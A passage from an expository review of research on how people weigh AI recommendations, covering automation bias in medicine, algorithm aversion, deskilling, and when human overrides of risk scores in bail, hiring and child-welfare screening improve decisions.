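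This is compatible with the experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice. A radiologist who moves halfway towards every prediction, whatever its quality, will lose half the benefit when the AI is right and make half its error when it is wrong. Someone who looks only at her mistakes when the AI is wrong will call her biased towards the machine, but in both cases her problem is that she can't tell good predictions from bad ones.

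Doctors using language models can miss just as much of the potential benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked the model the wrong questions, fixed on their own first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit from access to GPT-4 but not a modest one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites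 a later trial of GPT-4 that did find a modest improvement.

### Biased models and their explanations

In most of these experiments the wrong recommendations were scattered among right ones, but a model can also be consistently wrong about one kind of patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The predictions they saw came from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, which, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

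Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation in the form of an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore didn't clearly show the benefit many people expect from explanations, which is that a clinician who sees that a model has based its pneumonia prediction on an irrelevant part of the image will discount the prediction.

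Pesapane and colleagues also found that heatmaps did not reliably protect radiologists from automation bias in mammography. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they suggested that radiologists may misread the patterns or give too much weight to the AI's stated confidence when the image is ambiguous. More general experiments on explanations have had similarly mixed results.

Outside the laboratory, clinicians can use a poor model for a long time without realising how poor it is. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff when it estimates that a patient is developing sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could recognise individual false alerts but had no practical way to see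 the overall error rate, because they saw alerts one patient at a time and missed cases produced no alert.

### Trials with real patients

The largest trials of doctors using AI in hospitals have had good results, although the laboratory studies suggested there would be problems. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which an AI first scored it for risk. High-scoring mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could also see the AI's output.

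The Sánchez review reports that radiologists using the AI in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and did 44% less reading. It also reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

Radiologists using the AI could find more cancers overall and still clear women whose cancers it had failed to score highly. The trial checked for this by counting interval cancers, which come to light between one screening round and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or roughly 82 women against 93 if the groups were equal in size. The difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with the AI to 18% more. But the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin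 set before the trial. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

MASAI doesn't rule out automation bias among its radiologists, who may have overlooked cancers in mammograms with low scores, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did. But in a screening programme, the software's errors are few compared with its tens of thousands of correct results, and the women in the trial gained more from the correct results than they lost from the errors. The trial tested one AI system in one country's programme, and nobody yet knows how the system affects deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

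Colonoscopy trials have had similar results. They usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites two trials of software that highlights possible growths on the live video. The software raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058 patients. Most of the gain in the first trial came from growths under a centimetre, and neither trial followed patients long enough to see whether fewer developed cancer.

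In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and classed 121 as positive. They warn against treating this as an estimate of how well doctors and AI perform together, because the studies measured very different things and few followed patients. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared doctors with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. In the other 31, doctors who improved with AI might still have done worse than the AI alone.

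### Do doctors lose skill?

The colonoscopy trials measured doctors' performance while the software was running. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how the same kind of doctor performs once it is switched off. Their question reflects Bainbridge's old concern about operators who no longer do the work by hand. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of lost skill after AI use and found only the Budzyń study.

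Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection software into routine practice. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed the procedures. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom at least one adenoma was found, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for other recorded factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period.

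If the software caused this drop in detection, the loss is large compared with the 9 to 14 points that doctors gained in the trials while using it, and it affects patients whose doctor is working without it. But the study has no comparison group of endoscopists who never got the software. Detection might have fallen in those months anyway, because of the season, staffing or a change in the patients. A change in the patients is a particular concern in the later period, because some patients were by then having AI-assisted colonoscopies and the study includes only those who did not. If patients more likely to have adenomas tended to get the AI, the detection rate among the rest would fall without any doctor getting worse. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if they were recorded.

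The uncertainty may also be greater than it looks. The published 95% interval for the fall, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, comes from treating all 1,443 procedures as unrelated. But only 19 people performed them, and if some of those people changed much more than others, the true interval is wider.

Even a real fall would not necessarily mean that the doctors had lost skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced endoscopist to forget what an adenoma looks like. She may instead have got used to the software drawing a box around anything suspicious, and searched less actively when it was off. This habit might disappear after a few days of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. To tell which had happened, a study would need to follow the same doctors for longer after the software was removed, preferably alongside a randomly chosen comparison group who had never used it.

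Liu and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for a separate concern about trainees. A student who has always had AI suggest the diagnosis may never learn to reach one alone. A before-and-after study like the Polish one could not detect this, because the student would have no earlier skill to measure against.

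## Why do people defer to some recommendations and reject others?

Radiologists gave good predictions too little weight in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but often followed bad ones in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Jovchevski and colleagues divide the usual explanations of deference into two kinds, much as Skitka did. Either people don't look at other evidence, or they look at it but trust the machine more. An examining body needs to know which explanation applies, because making the video of a driving test easier to watch will not help if examiners already watch it but still believe the software.

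### The effort of checking and of disagreeing

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had actually chosen the figures. Participants marked the figure for each table correct or incorrect, and half also had to type the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

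The participants who had to type a value corrected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result but leaves out that these participants also rejected fewer correct figures. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the extra typing and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people reluctant to call any figure wrong, rather than worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

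That reluctance can still harm candidates. If an examiner has to write a justification for overriding a machine's fail, but not for confirming it, she will probably override fewer fails, including fails that are incorrect.

Having to type a number makes disagreeing take more effort, but it doesn't make checking harder. The errors that participants caught are better evidence about checking. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules, although those rules were printed on every screen. There were only a few tables of each kind, so the exact percentages may not mean much, but the gap is far larger than any effect of the typing requirement.

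*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduce over-reliance under certain conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so an easy explanation helps most when the task is hard.

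Participants in many experiments may also have little reason to make an effort. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus, which had no effect. But the bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth, so it was worth only about 7.5 pence on average. A driving examiner who could lose her job over a bad decision has much more reason to check a recommendation.

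### Early experience and self-confidence

Trust formed in the first few uses of a system might persist after the system starts making mistakes. Romeo and Conti describe a 116-person experiment by Nourani and colleagues. Participants who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

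Beck and colleagues found no such effect in their much larger experiment. The first three figures were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no measurable difference to how they handled the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or judged each figure separately. Participants also had to discover the early errors themselves, which may matter because anyone who missed all three would have thought the AI had made no mistakes. Examiners, too, often learn that the software was wrong only if they catch the error or a candidate successfully appeals.

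Low confidence in one's own judgement is another proposed cause of deference, but it is not the whole explanation, because people can hold a clear opinion and still follow an AI against it, at least in a game. Klingbeil and colleagues tested this by having players decide whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's past choices. Jovchevski and colleagues report the results for players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate. Without advice, 6% of these players cooperated. When they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI, 44% did. A human expert's advice had no significant effect.

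Confidence is also a poor guide to who will resist wrong advice. In Bond and colleagues' study of 30 doctors, summarised by Romeo and Conti, wrong automated readings of heart traces cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology trainees and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. Confidence predicted accuracy only among the cardiology trainees, so it seems to help only when a person has the relevant skill.

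Deferring because one is unsure can also be sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, however unsure the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that an AI has seen few applicants with irregular incomes, but defers to it on such an applicant anyway. This is a convincing case of bias because the officer knows about a specific weakness. If a reviewer knows only that the software usually does better than she does, she has good reason to follow it, even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result.

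### Workload and time pressure

Automation bias appears even when people have a single task, although people in the gauge-watching experiments missed failures only when they had other work to do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated computer system. Even in the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support.

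Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI and with and without a time limit. In 560 estimates made with AI, the experts switched from their own assessment to a conflicting AI recommendation 67 times. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. The time limit did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

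An experiment by Cao and colleagues, also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that having less time for the final decision did increase the influence of an AI's suggestion, though people resisted the suggestion more on a spatial reasoning task. The experiment had only 40 participants. Together these studies suggest that giving examiners more time would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Fear of blame

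A reviewer can follow a machine she doesn't trust because following it is safer for her. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts reoffending. Many did not consider such software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They also cite NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors who want to prescribe against its recommendations risk being labelled "overprescribers", and some fear for their licences.

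Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since it comes from institutional pressure rather than trust. But the effect on a wrongly failed candidate is the same whether the examiner upheld the result out of trust or fear.

Evidence that accountability helps is mixed. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites earlier research in which people who felt accountable examined decisions more thoroughly and considered more information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Romeo and Conti are more sceptical. They cite an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI's help. Emphasising participants' responsibility did not significantly increase their checking, but telling them that the system could be wrong did. The experiment could have been too small to detect a modest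 benefit from accountability.

The effect probably depends on what people expect to be held responsible for. Examiners have a reason to check the machine's recommendation if they are responsible for every wrong result, but a reason to agree with it if they are responsible only for their overrides. None of these experiments compared the two situations, so the evidence that people defer because they fear contradicting a machine comes from surveys and case descriptions, which cannot show how often the fear changes a decision.

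### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. Participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

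Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from an image and forecasting the popularity of songs.

The two sets of experiments differ in what participants knew. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues mainly tested how people respond to advice before they know how accurate it is. People may expect a great deal of a machine until they see it fail. In support of this, most participants in an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. An ordinary mistake may then count more against the machine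 because people didn't expect it to make any.

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

People may object to handing over the whole decision. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

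Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another suggestion, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This does not fit Logg and colleagues' tasks very well, because someone guessing how popular a song will be is not really deciding for anyone. People's preferences also aren't fixed. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided in a simple choice between a human and an algorithm, but many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it.

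An experienced examiner who compares the software's result with her own is in the situation where Logg and colleagues found the least appreciation. But if she rarely discovers the software's mistakes, she has not had the experience that produced aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. A single obvious error could quickly change her attitude, even if the software remained more accurate than she was.

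### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also accept a recommendation about one person and reject the same recommendation about another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use "selective adherence" to mean following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using predictions from an algorithm or a human expert. Romeo and Conti report that participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores.

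Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence in only one of the two experiments that tested for it. The first of their three experiments, with 605 participants, tested only automation bias. In the second, with 904, selective adherence appeared for human advice as well as algorithmic advice. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, it did not appear. The evidence that officials behave this way is therefore weaker than the usual summary implies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

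In three experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured automation bias by testing whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert, and they found none. A reviewer who follows bad advice equally from both would show no bias on this measure, but she would still uphold an algorithm's mistaken decision to fail a candidate.

Romeo and Conti also cite a study of 124 police officers by Selten and colleagues. It found confirmation bias rather than automation bias, as officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement. Romeo and Conti object that such results do not explain why other experts follow wrong advice they claim to distrust.

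A licensing authority could easily miss selective adherence in its statistics. Suppose examiners reverse 30% of the software's wrong fails overall, but 45% for one group of candidates and 15% for another of equal size. The overall figure would be the same if they had reversed 30% for each group.

### Is excessive trust a sufficient explanation?

Romeo and Conti conclude that trust is a central cause of over-reliance but not the only one. In one study they reviewed, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance among 223 dermatologists. In another, radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than human advice, but relied on it anyway. Similarly, the students in Skitka's experiment followed an aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability.

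Beck and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that attitudes matter. A week before the task, 1,230 of their participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors, and these views predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall.

But four of the seven scored figures in this experiment were wrong, so anyone inclined to answer "incorrect" would tend to do well, and the sceptics did reject more of the correct figures. With software that is right 90% of the time, the same inclination could easily make them less accurate than people who like AI. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

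High general trust in AI was not enough to produce automation bias when Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with the public. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in AI averaged 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. When the advice was wrong, neither attitudes to AI nor knowledge and experience of it predicted who would follow the advice.

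The more specific belief that AI is more accurate than humans may still have contributed. On balance, the public agreed with it and the cadets disagreed. A person can find AI exciting and useful, which raises her trust score, without expecting it to identify aircraft better than she can.

The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and many of them may have switched because they had no idea which answer was right. The statistical model doesn't directly support this explanation, since practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of ability.

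Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The researchers take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But they set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. Cadets who gave it more weight were trusting a description unrelated to its accuracy. An examiner who relies on a supplier's claim that its marking software has passed extensive tests could make the same mistake.

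## When does a human override improve the decision?

For pass/fail decisions, human review improves on the machine alone only if the reviewer reverses more wrong results than right ones. In every 1,000 results, Reviewer A, one of the two reviewers compared earlier, reversed 30 wrong ones and 18 right ones, a net gain of 12 right results. If she had reversed only 5 wrong results and the same 18 right ones, the licensing body would have had 13 fewer right results than without her.

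Put another way, more than half of her overrides have to be right. In the earlier notation, where m is the machine's accuracy, a the rate at which she accepts right results and r the rate at which she rejects wrong ones, review helps if

(1 − m)·r > m·(1 − a)

which can be rearranged as

r / (1 − a) > m / (1 − m)

A reviewer's overrides correct more errors than they introduce if the probability that she reverses a wrong result, divided by the probability that she reverses a right one, exceeds the odds that the software is right. If the software is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

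Reviewer A reversed 30% of the wrong results and 2% of the right ones, so she was 15 times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a right one. If the supplier improves the software to 95% accuracy and her rates stay the same, she will correct 15 results in every 1,000 but make 19 right ones wrong, so her review will reduce overall accuracy.

### When one error costs more than the other

To give false passes and false fails different weights, let C_p be the cost of a false pass and C_f the cost of a false fail. Let p be the probability that a candidate is competent, given everything the examiner knows, including the machine's result. If she overturns a fail, the expected cost is (1 − p)·C_p, because the candidate may be incompetent. If she upholds it, the expected cost is p·C_f. Overturning the fail is the better choice when

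p > C_p / (C_p + C_f)

If a false pass and a false fail are equally harmful, an examiner should overturn a fail when she thinks the candidate is more than 50% likely to be competent. If a false pass is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 80%, so she should uphold the fail of a candidate she thinks is 70% likely to be competent.

The same threshold makes passes easier to overturn. At a ratio of 4 to 1, she should overturn a pass if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the candidate is incompetent.

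She needs much stronger evidence to overturn a fail than to overturn a pass. Suppose 90% of the software's fails and 90% of its passes are right. Before she looks at the drive, the odds that a failed candidate is competent are 1 to 9, and she needs odds of 4 to 1 to overturn the fail. The evidence from the drive must therefore be 36 times as likely from a competent candidate as from an incompetent one. To overturn a pass, the evidence need only be 2.25 times as likely from an incompetent candidate as from a competent one.

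A reviewer's overrides can also make the results more accurate but leave the authority worse off, if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If all 48 of Reviewer A's overrides turned fails into passes, she spared 30 competent candidates a false fail and created 18 false passes. When a false pass does four times as much harm as a false fail, those 18 do as much harm as 72 false fails, which outweighs the 30 she prevented. At least 39 of her 48 overrides would have to be right for them to do more good than harm.

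The cost ratio is a policy choice, so the authority should set it. If it leaves the ratio to each examiner, two examiners who agree completely about a candidate may still decide differently, and their overrides will reflect their strictness as much as their skill.

### The broken leg

The best reason to override a machine is that the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks, which economists call private information. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In a driving test, the sensors might record harsh braking and a swerve across the line as serious faults, while the examiner saw a child run into the road.

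A broken leg is easy to verify and settles the question by itself. Most reasons for doubting a machine are weaker, but a reviewer with permission to override can easily mistake them for equally strong evidence. For instance, an examiner may feel that a nervous candidate drives better than his result suggests, even though nervousness has little to do with whether he saw a cyclist.

Research comparing experts with formulas gives some indirect evidence of how often decisive facts occur. In "clinical" prediction an expert weighs the information in her head, while in "mechanical" prediction a formula combines it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl looked at 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*,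 Grove, Zald and colleagues found that it was about 10% more accurate on average, and that it did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

If broken-leg cases were common and experts recognised them reliably, experts should have won many of these comparisons. So either such cases are rare, or experts lose as much accuracy by acting on false ones as they gain from real ones. We can't determine which from the averages.

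Studies comparing formulas with human judgment do not settle whether a reviewer should be able to override the machine. The formula had no substantial advantage in more than half of the studies that Grove and colleagues examined. These studies also compared the two methods over a whole set of cases, whereas a reviewer can follow the machine in 995 cases and override it in five. She may be right about those five even if she is a worse judge than the machine overall.

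### When the decision hides the answer

Counting the results that overrides corrected or spoiled requires knowing which results were right, and in real decisions this is often impossible. If a learner passes a driving test, any later crashes and offences provide at least some evidence. If the learner fails, he doesn't drive, and nobody finds out whether he would have driven safely. This gap in the data is called the selective labels problem.

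When an examiner changes the machine's fail to a pass, the candidate goes on to drive, and the authority may learn from the candidate's safety record that she was wrong. If she changes a pass to a fail, there is no driving record to show whether she was right. Comparing the safety records of the drivers she passed with the machine's predictions doesn't solve this, because she chose whom to pass, perhaps for reasons that aren't in the file.

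Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone they liked. An "exception" meant hiring an applicant while one with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

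The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because the typical worker left after 99 days and the firms paid for weeks of training. In data covering 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, workers stayed 6% to 7% less time when the exception rate of the manager who hired them was one standard deviation higher. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed longer.

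Introducing the test still improved hiring, with workers staying about 25% longer afterwards. But Hoffman and colleagues estimate that the gain was only about 9% at sites where the rate at which managers overruled the test was one standard deviation above average.

To get round selective labels, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for yellows stayed in the job about 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer. This only partly solves the problem, because applicants who were eventually hired may have been better than those who never were.

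The firms' records also didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The pattern still held, however, when there were at least as many green applicants as hires. Managers might also have been looking for productive workers rather than loyal ones, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the six firms that measured output per hour.

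They compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, but did not test whether the second group would have done better making none. It may be that a few exceptions help and some managers make far too many.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of 37,855 cases, rejecting 54% of its recommendations to detain but only 12% of its recommendations to release.

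A lenient judge may see more misconduct because she releases more people. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate under each judge with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, an increase of about 15%. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

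These estimates depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. The court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The defendants of a judge who released nearly everyone therefore show roughly how the whole group would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at different release rates.

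Without this method, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The limits of that range come from assuming either that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone. Among the defendants the judges did release, 15.9% committed misconduct, so the judges seem to have released a slightly riskier group than random selection would have. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could be chance. The 69% is also very uncertain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The finding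 that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer, and it held up under several other methods of estimation.

It also doesn't seem to come from judges pursuing some other goal. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

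### Screeners who were shown the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced a more encouraging result. Call screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, a "mandatory" label appears, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For more than a year, the fault turned some of the inputs into zeros, so some of the scores were wrong.

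De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed 11,802 of these reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They worked out what each score should have been and used that to judge whether the displayed score was wrong. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, because they didn't need to know what later happened to children whose cases nobody investigated. But the corrected score is still only the algorithm's estimate from the right inputs, and that estimate can also be wrong.

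Screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. After investigators visited the families, the agency took on more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. This last comparison again has the problem of selective labels, because it covers only families that the screeners chose to investigate.

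Screeners responded less strongly to false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels. They investigated about 71% of the correctly labelled cases, so they presumably overrode about 29% of the right labels. They were therefore only about one and a half times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one. If every departure from a right label were a mistake, overriding at that ratio would improve decisions overall only if fewer than 60% of the labels were right.

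Some departures from the score were justified. The county expected screeners to consider things the score left out, such as what the caller had said and whether anyone had recently investigated the family. A screener could have good reason not to send an investigator to a high-risk household that had just had a visit. Applying the break-even condition requires knowing the right decision in each case, and a correctly calculated risk score does not provide that.

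The screeners coped better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Radiologists in the eye-tracking study had the opposite difficulty, missing cancers that the software left unmarked. One likely reason is that a screener had to listen to every call and decide on it, whatever the score, while a radiologist can skim an area with no mark on it. The screeners could also open the original records, where a family's history was still visible even if the algorithm had counted it as zero, so the fault created broken-leg cases, in which a human has relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

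### Averages across many experiments

Most laboratory experiments avoid selective labels because the researchers know the right answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone.

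The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher scorer tends to be the one that was luckier in that experiment. But this can't easily explain why the results differed so much depending on who was better at the task. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone, and beat people by 0.46 where people were better alone.

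One research team's experiments illustrate the pattern with two tasks, using participants from the same pool and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so accepting every AI recommendation would have been more accurate. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this, but it fits the break-even condition, which depends on telling right results from wrong ones.

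An examining body has the most reason to buy software that assesses candidates better than its examiners do, but examiners' overrides are least likely to improve that software's decisions.

Combinations of a person and an AI did particularly badly when the task was a choice between fixed options, such as pass or fail, losing 0.27 on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In those, the combination did better than either alone, but with so few results the gain could be due to chance.

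Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern, although the two analyses share few studies. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when the work was divided between person and AI, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

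AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for the newer analysis. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Both analyses also cover very varied experiments, so neither average is a forecast for a particular exam.

### What useful overrides have in common

The bail study offers the best clues to what separates good overrides from bad ones, because its better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. To see what else the judges were using, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the information available to the original one. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so whatever else they were considering must have helped. The worse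 judges did less well than their imitation, so the extra information they used was mostly noise.

The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the "high-skill" group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably did worse.

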